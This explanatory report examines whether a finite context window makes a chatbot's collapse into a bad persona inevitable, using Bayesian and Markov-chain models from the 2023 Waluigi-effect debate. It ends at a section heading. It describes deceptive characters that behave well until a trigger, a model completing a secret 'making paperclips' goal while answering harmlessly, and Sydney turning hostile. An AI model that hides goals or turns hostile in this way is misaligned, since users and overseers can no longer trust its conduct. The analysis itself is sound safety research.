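# Does a Limited Context Window Make a Language Model's Persona Collapse Inevitable?

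## The claim and the ideas behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn one into a chatbot by having it write one speaker's part in a dialogue, and they train it so that this speaker consistently comes across as helpful, honest, polite and unwilling to assist with crimes. The character a model presents through its manner, values and conduct is its persona. Sometimes a model gradually moves away from its intended persona during a conversation, which is called "persona drift". In this report, "persona collapse" means a lasting switch to an undesirable persona.

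In March 2023, several writers on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that collapse follows from the way these models work. A model can take only a limited amount of recent text into account, so it keeps losing evidence that the chatbot has behaved well. In their view, a single bad act is enough to establish that the chatbot is a bad character, so any conversation that goes on long enough must end with the model playing that character.

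This matters more now that companies sell models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the most capable public models, advertises engineering work that runs for days and a lead agent that coordinates hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-million chance of turning bad at each step. A user with a fifty-reply chat would almost certainly never see it happen, but in a job where a thousand agents took a thousand steps each, it would happen about once. If that agent had access to someone's files, it would matter a great deal whether it recovered on the next step or stayed bad.

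"Persona collapse" can also mean a lack of variety among the many characters a model plays, which is unrelated to one character changing as a conversation grows. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 1,144 invented people to play, each specified along 26 dimensions such as age, country and political leaning, and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. The simulated people were too alike. One model chose the middle option on a five-point scale for 83.7% of its answers.

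### Tokens, windows and sampling

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens fill about 500 pages, which is roughly 400 tokens per page. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows*, the developer's instructions, every message so far, the definitions and results of any tools the model has used, and the reply in progress, including the reasoning that precedes it, all count toward this limit.

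Context windows have grown. GPT-3, whose descendants powered the first ChatGPT, started with a window of 2,048 tokens. Anthropic now lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2 and its other recent models, and 200,000 for older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A million tokens is about 2,500 pages. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot, so good conduct early in a full window may have less effect than good conduct a page ago.

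What happens at the limit of the context window depends on the software around the model. On Anthropic's programming interface, a request fails if its input exceeds the window. Chat interfaces can instead drop the oldest text first, which is the case the 2023 argument addresses. A third option, compaction, replaces earlier messages with a summary, and Anthropic says that this lets chats on its paid plans continue "indefinitely in most cases". Compaction complicates the argument a little, because a one-line summary can preserve evidence of an assistant's good behaviour over its last thousand replies. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, beyond its million-token window, and improves its output by using its own notes.

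The system prompt contains the developer's instructions and comes before the conversation. The model stores nothing between requests, so the surrounding program sends the system prompt and the conversation history each time. A developer can therefore drop old messages and still keep the system prompt in the context window.

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token from this list and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new list from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the routine almost always picks the most probable token; at 1.0, it draws each token with the probability the model assigned. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation for running that model on Amazon's cloud service, lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature. It also allows a slight trim of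 the list, which discards the least probable tokens up to a combined one percent. Trimming matters for any claim that something must happen "eventually", because it gives some continuations a probability of exactly zero. Without it, even a very improbable continuation will turn up if the sampling goes on long enough.

If the window has a fixed size and the model has no notes outside it, the text in the window determines the probabilities of everything the model may write next. A random process whose next step depends only on its present state is a Markov chain. Here the state is the entire content of the window, so the number of possible states is astronomical but finite. (Strictly, this describes a model that continues text alone. A human user brings in material from outside, and the description then holds only if the user's messages, too, depend on nothing but the recent text.)

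### A mixture of characters

So far there are tokens and probabilities, and no characters. The characters come in with a particular view of what the probabilities represent.

In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. That text comes from millions of real and invented speakers, and predicting a line of dialogue well requires some grasp of who is speaking. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that its replies as an assistant fit their preferences. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the current form of the view that pre-training produces a model that can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas (2022) and the forum author janus (2022).

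Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, the forum post from which the claim about collapse descends, stated the idea in mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(next token | character, text)

The sum runs over all the characters who might be speaking. The first factor is a character's posterior, meaning the probability that this is the one speaking, given the text so far. The second is the probability that this character would produce the token at this point. The posteriors serve as weights, and they change with the text according to Bayes's rule:

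P(character | text) ∝ P(character) × P(text | character)

A character's weight is proportional to its prior (its weight before the conversation began) multiplied by the probability that the character would have produced the text now in the window.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two characters, a polite one with a weight of 0.9 and a rude one with a weight of 0.1. The polite character insults the user in one reply out of a thousand, and the rude character in one out of five. The formula applies to whole replies as well as to tokens, so the chance that the next reply contains an insult is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the rude character.

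If the insult comes, the rude character's weight rises from 10% to 96%. If the reply is civil, the weight falls only to 8.2%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. It is 200 to 1 in favor of the rude character for the insult but only about 1.25 to 1 against it for the civil reply, and most of the argument about collapse rests on this difference.

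The formula is a simplified description of the model. A network has no built-in table of characters with weights beside them, and how well the formula describes it is an empirical matter. Some evidence favors it. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone asks Claude Opus 4 what makes it different from other assistants, and the researchers begin the model's private reasoning with an unfinished remark about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the remark with "making paperclips", a stock motive of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. A few words were enough to bring in a different character, and it was the kind that worries people here, one that has bad aims but behaves politely. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded such a goal.

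Other behaviour fits less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself and apologised. Hardly any real people or fictional characters talk like that. Marks and colleagues suspect a failed attempt to portray one character with clashing traits. They may be right, but that kind of explanation could fit almost any odd behaviour, and they are unsure how complete their account is. The argument for collapse also requires the weights on those characters to change by Bayes's rule with roughly correct likelihood ratios, which doesn't follow even if characters do govern an assistant's behaviour.

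The theory also has a mathematical difficulty. The summary of a planned paper on it, posted in the thread under Nardo's post, concedes that the breakdown into characters is not unique, and that this threatens to make the theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". In the example above, a single moody character whose insults become much more likely after a first insult could replace the pair. With the right numbers, this character would produce every text with exactly the same probability as the pair did, so no one could tell from the output whether there were two characters or one. Nardo borrowed words from quantum physics for the mixture ("superposition", "amplitude", "collapse") but told a commenter that readers should take the mathematical terms loosely.

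### The conjecture of March 2023

Nardo's post appeared on 3 March 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney, to testers. Some of them found that it turned hostile. The post's title refers to an effect that forum users had already noticed. *Waluigi Effect*, a LessWrong glossary entry (Byrnes, 2023), defines it as the ease with which a prompt can switch a chatbot from one personality to the opposite one. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi is a hero and Waluigi is his evil counterpart. In forum usage, a luigi is the well-behaved character that the developer wants, and a waluigi is a bad character that can behave well for a while and then reveal itself.

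Nardo's own illustration is a chatbot whose prompt makes it profess a hatred of croissants. The bot might be sincere. It might also be a croissant lover in hiding from a breakfast tyranny, and so far both would have written the same lines. (Nardo had several reasons, many of them drawn from the conventions of fiction, for expecting such doubles to carry real weight in the mixture.)

The Waluigi effect concerns what a user can deliberately bring out. The conjecture, which Nardo called tentative, does not require a hostile user: "The waluigi eigen-simulacra are attractor states of the LLM." A simulacrum is a simulated character, and an attractor is a state that a system tends towards and then stays near. The argument does not depend on the prefix "eigen-".

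Nardo argues that some behaviour, such as openly praising croissants, is likely for the waluigi and very unlikely for the luigi. Since the waluigi has some weight in the mixture, the chatbot has some chance of behaving that way at every step. Once it does, the luigi's weight drops to practically nothing, and Nardo takes this drop to be permanent. The reverse cannot happen, on this account, because the waluigi is imitating the luigi, so no behaviour is likely for the luigi and very unlikely for the waluigi. Collapse therefore becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer, and a single line of dialogue is enough to cause it.

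Nardo saw the same asymmetry in the published conversations with Sydney. In those examples, the bot switched from polite to rude but never back again. Nardo's explanation was that "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite." However, the examples are weak evidence for a general law. They came from a list of cases in which Bing behaved badly, which is unlikely to include many conversations that went wrong and then recovered. Users may also have taken a screenshot of a startling insult and stopped there, before the bot could become polite again.

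Nardo tied the asymmetry to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that each observation provides for the true hypothesis. Its value depends on which hypothesis is true. In the example above, each reply from the rude character provides an average of 0.88 units of evidence that the speaker is the rude character, while each reply from the polite character provides only a quarter as much evidence, 0.22 units, that the speaker is the polite one. The argument as first published has a flaw, because the second rate is still above zero. As commenters soon pointed out, the evidence from civil replies adds up, so a model with unlimited memory could stay polite forever with substantial probability.

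Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, answered them in the thread under the post: "The crux of the matter is the limited memory of an LLM." Demski agreed that with unlimited memory, every good act would add a little evidence against the waluigi. But with a context window, he argued, old evidence drops out as new evidence comes in, so the waluigi's weight falls to some small value and stays there. The chance of the model turning into the waluigi then stops shrinking towards zero, so it must eventually happen.

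Demski's version of the argument depends on the limited context window, whereas Nardo's rests on the asymmetry between good and bad acts and, if it worked, would apply even to a model with a perfect memory. Nardo accepted that a finite window tilts the process towards waluigis, but gave up the word "inevitable" because a model can also get stuck in states that are neither good nor evil, such as repeating one word endlessly. Nardo also came to doubt that "attractor" was the right term, having meant that the luigi's weight can grow only slowly and reversibly, whereas the waluigi's can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there.

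The claim is that a language model will eventually present a bad character, and go on presenting it, if three conditions hold. First, the model weighs characters by Bayes's rule, using only the text in its context window. Second, a bad character that can pass for the good one has some weight at the start. Third, one bad act is nearly conclusive evidence for the bad character, while each good act is weak evidence for the good one.

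### Four meanings of "inevitable"

That conclusion runs several things together, and the 2023 discussion moved between them without much notice. To call the collapse of a persona inevitable can mean any of the following:

1. A bad act occurs at some time with probability one.
2. Once the model has turned bad, it stays bad. In the language of Markov chains, the bad persona is an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves after entering it. If the process leaves only very rarely, the state is nearly absorbing.
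3. The model is bad most of the time in the long run. This can be true even if no single bad spell is permanent. It depends on how the slip rate, the chance per step of passing from the good persona to a bad one, compares with the return rate, the chance per step of passing back.
4. The model turns bad within a conversation of realistic length.

The first statement predicts only a single bad act, so one insult in ten million replies, followed at once by an apology, would make it true. Almost any source of randomness that never fully rules out an insult will eventually produce one, just as it will eventually produce any other unlikely reply that it never rules out. Demski's argument, if its assumptions hold, shows that a bad act will happen, but it does not by itself show that bad behavior will be permanent. A context window that loses old civil replies will also lose an old insult, so insults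 will remain in the window only if the bad character keeps producing new ones. Nardo's claim that the luigi vanishes permanently therefore needs separate support.

Certainty about a single act can be very different from the third statement, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a model slips into the bad persona once in a million replies on average and recovers after ten, bad acts are certain to keep occurring for as long as it runs. Yet it spends only about one reply in 100,000 in that persona, and a developer might reasonably treat that as a rare fault to monitor.

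The fourth statement is the one most users would care about, and it is largely independent of the others. An event that is certain in the limit may still take longer, on average, than any conversation will last. A model might also turn bad on the second page, as Sydney did with some testers, while everything it has written is still inside the window. In that case, forgetting cannot be the cause. One commenter under Nardo's post made nearly this observation at the time, recalling that bad characters seemed to emerge sooner than the size of GPT-3's window would suggest. Another had never seen it happen and suspected that the short examples were cherry-picked.

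Realistic lengths have changed since then and now vary widely by use. A fifty-reply chat will rarely come close to filling a million-token window, so Demski's mechanism will rarely apply to it. An agent that runs for several days can fill the same window many times over.

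## Calculating the odds of a turn with and without a limited window

Nardo argues that a chatbot with some chance of turning bad at every step must eventually turn bad. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that this doesn't follow. If the chance stays the same, the chatbot is certain to turn eventually, but if the chance keeps shrinking, it may never turn. The chance does shrink here, because each good act makes it a little more likely that the character is good.

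Whether a bad act is certain to happen eventually depends on how fast its chance shrinks. If the chance is 1/2 at the first step, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of getting through n steps without a bad act is 1/(n + 1). This approaches zero as n grows, so a bad act is certain eventually. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of never seeing a bad act is exactly one half. In general, a run has a nonzero chance of staying good forever only if the chances of a bad act at all the steps add up to a finite total.

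### Unlimited memory

Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, put numbers on Gao's objection. Luigi always prints the letter A. Waluigi prints A or B with equal chance. Each starts with a weight of one half. A single B proves that the character is waluigi, while each A is twice as probable under luigi and so doubles the odds in luigi's favor. After n As in a row:

P(waluigi | n As) = 1/(2^n + 1)

P(next token is B | n As) = 1/(2(2^n + 1))

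The chance of a B is therefore 1/4 at the first token, then 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18, and it soon roughly halves with each token. The chance that the first n tokens are all As is (1 + 2^−n)/2, which approaches one half as n grows but never drops below it, so the chance of seeing a B never exceeds 50%, however long the run.

Waluigi's starting weight was also 50%, and this is no coincidence. If its current weight is w, the next token is a B with probability w/2, in which case the weight jumps to 1. Otherwise the next token is an A, and the weight falls to (w/2)/(1 − w/2). Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives w again. The expected change is therefore zero, which makes the weight a martingale. In the long run the weight either jumps to 1, because a B has appeared, or sinks towards 0. Its average across runs stays at one half, so half of all runs must end each way.

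The same thing happens with the polite and rude characters from the earlier example. An insult raises the rude character's weight from 10% to 96%, but has only a 2% chance of occurring. A civil reply has a 98% chance and lowers the weight to 8.2%. The expected weight is still 10%. Nardo was right that a bad act moves the weights much further than a good one, but bad acts are rarer by exactly enough to cancel this out. With perfect memory, the asymmetry produces no overall drift towards the bad character.

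We can get the same answer more intuitively, because sampling one token at a time from the mixture gives every text the same probability as tossing a coin once at the start and letting the chosen character write the whole text. Statisticians use this equivalence in practice. The method in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) simulates future observations one at a time, drawing each from a prediction based on all the data so far, and then calculates the unknown quantity from the completed data. If the predictions are Bayesian, the result is the ordinary posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces the argument to the mathematician Joseph Doob in 1949.

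If the model has unlimited memory and the luigi never misbehaves, the chance of ever seeing a bad act is at most the starting weight of the bad characters. If training cut that weight to one in a million, at most one conversation in a million would ever turn, even if every conversation ran forever.

### A window of ten tokens

Hebbar acknowledged that the claim might still hold for some kinds of imperfect predictor. Tom Shlomi replied with an example of a predictor with a ten-token context window. It applies the same rule as before, but only to the last ten tokens, as if the conversation had begun there.

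After ten As, waluigi's weight is 1/1025. An eleventh A cannot lower it, because the oldest A drops out of the window as the new one enters. From then on, the chance of a B is 1/2050 at every token. The probability of n more tokens without a B is (2049/2050)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so a B eventually appears with probability one. This is a numerical example of Demski's point about limited memory.

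The window makes no difference during the first ten tokens, because nothing has dropped out of it yet. Just under half of all runs (1,023 in 2,048) produce a B in that time, with or without the window. Of the remaining runs, only one in 1,025 would ever turn with unlimited memory, but all of them turn with the ten-token window, after another 2,050 tokens on average.

For a Bayesian with full memory, the expected change in a hypothesis's weight is always zero, even when a small fall is far more likely than a large rise. That rule fails with a limited window because lost evidence always shifts the weight in the same direction. A new A would lower waluigi's weight from 1/1025 to 1/2049, but losing an old A returns it to 1/1025. A B would raise it to 1, so the weight can only stay the same or rise. Nardo later illustrated this with a window that reads "311101011". The 3 is strong evidence that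 the text is not just a string of zeros and ones, but it is about to drop out of the window. Anyone who knows how the window works can therefore predict that the zeros-and-ones hypothesis will gain weight.

Shlomi's calculation implicitly assumes that the model treats the window as the whole conversation. Shlomi's waluigi prints only Bs once it has printed one. Ten As in a row at the thousandth token are therefore much stronger evidence for luigi than ten As at the start, since a waluigi would almost certainly have printed a B by then. If the window contained a clue that the conversation was already long, such as a mention of something "we discussed yesterday", a model that used this clue could infer that the missing text was probably all As too, and could assign waluigi a probability far below 1/1025.

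### How long the wait is

For a window of k tokens, the floor is 1/(2^k + 1), and the average wait, counted from the moment the window is full of As, is

2(2^k + 1) tokens.

With a window of 20 tokens, the wait for a turn is about 2.1 million tokens. With a window of 100 tokens, a quarter of a page, it is 2.5 × 10^30 tokens. A model writing a million tokens per second would take about six million times the age of the universe to produce that many.

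But a character that misbehaves at every other token is very easy to rule out. Let waluigi print B with a chance of r per token instead. The same reasoning gives

average wait = (1/r) × (1 + (1 − r)^−k).

If r is 0.01, the average wait is 373 tokens for a 100-token window and about 2.3 million for a 1,000-token window. The table gives the wait in tokens for other combinations, all with a starting weight of one half.

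| Window | B at 1 token in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,050 | 211 | 2,010 | 2.0 million |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 373 | 2,105 | 2.0 million |
| 1,000 | 2.1 × 10^301 | 2.3 million | 3,720 | 2.0 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | about 10^4,367 | about 3 × 10^437 | 3.7 million |

A larger window is very effective against characters that misbehave often but has little effect on those that misbehave rarely. For a character that misbehaves once in a million tokens on average, going from a ten-token window to a million-token window doesn't even double the wait. Good conduct is evidence against a character only to the extent that the character would have been expected to misbehave by now, so a window of k tokens provides little evidence against one that misbehaves less than once in k tokens. For large windows, the wait is shortest when the waluigi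 would misbehave about 1.3 times per window. The wait is then about 3.6 windows, or 3.6 million tokens for current models, which an agent that runs for days could reach.

That figure is not cause for much alarm, because it assumes the bad character starts with a weight of one half, which is far too high for a trained assistant. A smaller starting weight lengthens the wait almost in proportion. With a starting weight of one in a million, the 3.7 million tokens in the table's last row become 2.7 trillion, or about 860 years at 100 tokens per second. Forgetting also matters less than it might seem when misbehavior is rare. With the original weight of one half, 32% of runs in the last row turn within the first million tokens, while the whole conversation is still in the window.

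A sampling routine that trims the least probable one percent, as Amazon's documentation allows for Claude Fable 5, can change the answer. In Hebbar's example, the chance of a B falls below one percent after six As. The routine would never pick B from then on, so the chance of ever seeing one would go back to 49%, even with Shlomi's ten-token window. Trimming offers much less protection outside the example, because a model can produce an insult or a lie through a series of words that are each fairly probable.

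### Characters that wait for a trigger

Nardo conceded that the objectors might be right about the mathematics but proposed a different kind of waluigi. On this view, training has already eliminated the characters that print B half the time. The remaining characters are deceptive from the start, and each behaves perfectly until its own trigger phrase appears. The paperclip-maker that Marks and colleagues brought out in Claude Opus 4 resembles this type in that it had a secret goal and still gave the user a harmless answer.

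Good conduct is no evidence against such a character, because luigi and waluigi are equally likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the waluigi keeps its starting weight however long the conversation or the window. This answers Gao's objection that good acts make a turn less and less likely, but it also gives up the steady chance of a turn at every step, which Nardo's original argument depended on. If a waluigi has a chance r per token of misbehaving unprompted, each good token multiplies the odds of the waluigi by 1 − r, so good conduct leaves the odds unchanged only if r is 0.

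If only users can supply triggers, the model will never turn by itself, however long its window is. But the model might also write a trigger by chance. If a waluigi has a weight of 1% and always acts on its trigger, the first trigger has a 1% chance of turning the model bad. If the model stays good, that rules this waluigi out, and with unlimited memory it poses no further risk. With a limited window, the evidence eventually drops out, the weight returns to 1%, and the next trigger is as risky as the first. If the triggers come more than a window apart, it takes 100 triggers on average for the model to turn.

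So Demski's mechanism also works for Nardo's revised characters, but the wait is now counted in triggers. Nothing in the exchange indicates how often a model would write a trigger by accident.

Good conduct is also probably some evidence against a waluigi. As one commenter pointed out, authors who plan a twist usually leave subtle clues. If the hidden villains in the training text tend to show such clues, a long stretch without any counts against them, and the calculation with r applies again. Another commenter suggested a middle position, in which evidence against a deceptive character becomes harder and harder to find, so that luigi's weight levels off at, say, 80%. This is possible only if the waluigi might never reveal itself. Even then, with unlimited memory, the chance of a later turn is at most the remaining 20%.

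### Whether "good forever" is one of the hypotheses

Hebbar's 50% depends on assigning a nonzero probability to luigi, a character that behaves well forever. But a language model only predicts what comes next, given what came before. The commenter TekhneMakre suspected that a model could assign a nonzero probability to every possible next act and still assign zero probability to good behavior that lasts forever.

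An old problem in probability theory shows that this can happen. Suppose that characters differ in how often they misbehave, and that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next act is bad after n good acts is 1/(n + 2). The chances are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the series from the start of this section that makes a bad act certain, even though there is no memory limit. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* discusses the same difficulty with ravens. If every proportion of black ravens is equally likely beforehand, the hypothesis that all ravens are black has a prior of zero, and no number of black ravens can raise its probability.

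One solution is to give the universal hypothesis some weight from the start. The chance of an exception after n cases then falls to 1/(n + 2)^2 (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), which leaves an even chance that no exception ever comes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that Solomonoff's prior, an idealized scheme that favors simple hypotheses, provides such a weight automatically, because it gives a non-zero prior to any hypothesis whose parameters a computer could calculate. A misbehavior rate of exactly zero surely qualifies. It is unclear whether training leaves anything similar in a neural network. TekhneMakre's doubt seems reasonable to me, since a character that simple may never have existed in the training text.

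The answer has limited importance for two reasons. First, if misbehavior rates are spread out evenly, a bad act is certain to come eventually, but it doesn't cause a collapse. After 1,000 good acts, the chance of a bad one is 1 in 1,002, and after that bad act the chance of another is still only 2 in 1,003. Second, a model with a limited window cannot represent "forever". It responds in the same way to every identical window of good conduct, so misbehavior will eventually come unless that response gives it a chance of exactly zero.

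### How closely real models follow the rule

These calculations assume that the model follows Bayes's rule perfectly within its window and loses only the information that falls outside it. Experiments with coin flips suggest that neither assumption is quite right.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed small open models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway through. Bayes's rule described the models' predictions well, but only if older flips were gradually discounted. The best fit multiplied the accumulated evidence by a fixed factor at every new flip, and this factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. That is equivalent to a memory of between about 1.4 and 11 flips, although all the flips were still in the window. If the same discounting applied to Hebbar's characters, it would keep waluigi's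 weight above a minimum, and the average wait for a B would be between 7 and 4,700 tokens, however large the window.

This fits Shlomi's prediction that most imperfections would act like a short window, because many small updates are harder to track than one big one. However, the coin in this experiment did change, and a sensible observer who suspected this would also have discounted the early flips. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 100 flips of coins that stayed the same. The smaller models often updated too little, but the larger ones frequently became too confident and pushed their predictions towards 0 or 1. A model that overcounts good conduct in this way would have a lower floor and a longer wait than the formula gives.

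In both experiments the models were given the flips, whereas a chatbot writes its own good or bad acts. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a test closer to the chatbot's situation. Models saw 50 flips and generated the next ones themselves, and the researchers checked whether the predictions stayed the same on average, as the zero-expected-change rule requires. Over 25 further flips they mostly did, but over 100 they drifted more often. These sequences are far too short to overflow a context window, so lost text cannot explain the drift. Falck and colleagues also note that if a model has a small chance p of departing from Bayesian behavior at each step, the chance of a departure within m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which becomes substantial on long runs. This is Nardo's reasoning applied to errors in general. The models in all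 three studies are well behind today's best, and none of the coin experiments involved good or bad characters.

### What the calculation establishes

The exchange establishes inevitability in only one of the four senses, that a bad act will occur at some time with probability one, and only under fairly strong assumptions. The conversation must go on forever, and the model's estimate of the character must depend only on the text in the window. After any window of good conduct, the chance of a bad act must stay above some fixed positive minimum, and the sampling routine must never discard the bad act.

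The model must also not get stuck in some other behavior first, such as endlessly repeating one word. If Shlomi's model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per token of entering such a loop permanently, about two thirds of the runs that got through the first ten tokens would get stuck in it and never print a B.

Shlomi defined the waluigi to stay bad after its first B, so the calculation cannot show that a bad persona lasts or that the model spends most of its time in one. It also does not show that a turn will happen within a conversation of realistic length. For a million-token window and a starting weight of one half, the average wait can range from about 3.6 million tokens to 10^301,030 or more, depending on how often the bad character misbehaves, and nobody in the 2023 exchange had an estimate of that rate.

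## Checking whether a bad persona can be left again

Shlomi's ten-token model must eventually print a B, but Shlomi stipulated that it would print only Bs afterwards. To find out whether a bad persona can end, we have to drop that stipulation and look at what the model prints after its first B.

### A full window as a Markov chain

Cleo Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023), published seventeen days after the original post, supplied the tools for checking this. Once the window is full, at each step the model adds a token to the end and the software deletes the one at the front. With a three-token window, "the dog and" might become "dog and the" and then "and the dog". The new window depends only on the old window and the random draw, so the process is a Markov chain. Two conversations that reach the same window therefore have the same probabilities for what follows, however differently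 they began. HLRS's blog post *Transformers as Markov processes* checks this description against the code of a small GPT model and identifies the line that crops overlong text.

GPT-3 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, which allows about 10^9628 different windows. Each window can lead to only 50,257 others in a single step, but after 2,048 steps none of the original text is left, and any window could in principle be reached from any other.

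A set of states can also be absorbing, if the chain never leaves the set but may move around inside it. Nardo uses both terms loosely, including for states and sets that are only nearly absorbing. The simplest example is a window filled with 2,048 zeros. The next token is almost certainly another zero, and once the oldest zero drops out, the window is unchanged. The model's input is therefore the same after the 5,000th zero as after the 3,000th, so a change is no more likely.

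Endless repetition of "the dog and" is a nearly absorbing set of three windows that repeat in a cycle. Another example is a long random string of zeros and ones, which tends to continue randomly. A commenter, Mikhail Samin, doubted the second example because a random string will sooner or later contain a pattern by chance, which the model may then continue. Nardo replied that this was unlikely.

Showing that a model is unlikely to leave a bad persona at any one step does not show that it will never leave. Nardo states as a lemma that if a state is nearly certain to persist for one step, it is nearly certain to persist for any number of steps, which is false. If the chance of leaving is one in a million per step, the chance of staying for ten million steps in a row is about 1 in 22,000. The original argument for collapse relies on small chances adding up over time, and the small chances of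 leaving a nearly absorbing state add up in the same way.

A stationary distribution is a set of shares, one for each window, that stays the same after another step of the chain. Every finite chain has at least one. According to *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), a chain has only one if it can eventually get from every window to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The fraction of time a single long run spends in each window then approaches that window's share. These shares give "bad most of the time in the long run" a precise meaning.

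Some readers doubted that token deletion matters much. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, predicted that basically all interesting behavior would happen within GPT-4's 32,000-token window. Nardo was tempted to defer to Nanda, but expected people to find ways to fill a window of any size. Agents that work for days now fill much larger windows.

### Nardo's three-token model

Nardo then built a small model of a waluigi. Its vocabulary has a friendly token F, an unfriendly token U and a null token N, which only pads short prompts. Luigi always prints F. Waluigi prints U if there is already a U in the window, and otherwise prints F with probability 0.9 and U with probability 0.1. Luigi starts with a weight of 0.9 and waluigi with 0.1, and the model applies Bayes's rule to the tokens in the window.

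After i friendly tokens and no unfriendly ones,

P(waluigi | i Fs) = 0.1 × 0.9^i / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^i)

and the chance that the next token is a U is one tenth of this. It starts at 1%, falls to 0.91% after one F and reaches 0.37% after ten. With a window of k tokens it can fall no further once the window is full of Fs, and the average wait for a U from then on is

10 + 90 × 0.9^−k tokens.

That is 268 tokens for a ten-token window, 3.4 million for a hundred-token window and about 5 × 10^95 for GPT-3's window. With unlimited memory, the chance of ever seeing a U would be 10%, which is waluigi's starting weight. With any finite window, a U is certain to appear eventually, as in Shlomi's version.

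The first U reduces luigi's weight to zero, since luigi never prints one. Waluigi prints another U whenever the window contains one, so the window soon contains only Us. The stationary distribution puts all its weight on that window, so the model is unfriendly 100% of the time in the long run.

The limited window makes the first U certain, but it doesn't make the collapse permanent. The collapse is permanent because of the rule that waluigi prints U whenever there is a U in the window, which is an assumption about the character. The model doesn't define what would happen if an F followed a U, because neither character could have written such a text and Bayes's rule would divide zero by zero.

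### Forgetting works in both directions

Hebbar's original waluigi had no such rule and always printed A or B with equal probability. Suppose we give this character to Shlomi's model with the ten-token window.

After the first B, luigi's weight is zero and the model prints As and Bs at random. Eventually it prints ten As in a row, which pushes the last B out of the window. This takes 2^11 − 2 = 2,046 tokens on average. With no B left in the window, waluigi's weight returns to 1/1025 and the chance of a B to 1/2050, the same as before the first B. The model keeps alternating between a clean window, which lasts 2,050 tokens on average, and a window containing a B, which lasts 2,046, so it spends about half its time in each state.

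That half reflects waluigi's starting weight, and the same holds for any mixture of characters whose habits don't change over time. Say we pick a character at random according to the starting weights, and it writes ten tokens. The model then adds an eleventh by Bayes's rule, and the software deletes the first. Because the character's habits don't change, tokens 2 to 11 have the same distribution as tokens 1 to 10. The mixture therefore gives a stationary distribution over windows, and it is the only one if every window stays reachable. In that case, each character's long-run average weight equals its starting weight. If training had cut waluigi's starting weight to one in a million, the model would still turn into waluigi again and again, but waluigi's average weight over an endless run would be one in a million.

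The same change has a large effect on Nardo's model. In the changed version, waluigi still prints F nine times out of ten after its first U. The table gives the average spell length in tokens for each condition.

| Window | Only Fs in the window | A U in the window | Share of time with a U in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 268 | 19 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 3.4 million | 376,000 | 10% |
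| 1,000 | 5.1 × 10^47 | 5.7 × 10^46 | 10% |

In the long run, 1% of the tokens are unfriendly regardless of window length, whereas in Nardo's version all of them are. The two versions have the same prior, memory limit and behavior before the first U.

Nardo also argues that longer windows make absorbing states "stickier". With a short window, the model has little evidence about which character is speaking, so it gives some probability to many continuations. More evidence makes it more confident and less likely to switch. The bad spells in the table do grow, from 19 tokens to 376,000 as the window grows from ten tokens to a hundred, but the friendly spells grow too, from 268 tokens to 3.4 million. A longer window makes both personas harder to leave, and here it hardly changes the balance between them once it holds a hundred tokens.

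After revealing itself, a waluigi might never behave well again, carry on as before, or do something in between. If the revealed waluigi in the ten-token A/B model printed an A one time in ten, a run of ten As would take 11 billion tokens on average. The spells of good behavior would still last only 2,050 tokens, so the model would be bad nearly all the time. The long-run outcome therefore depends heavily on how often a bad character behaves well after revealing itself. Nardo's explanation of Sydney's behavior, that rude people are sometimes polite, suggests that the model can return to good behavior.

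### Whether any state is strictly absorbing

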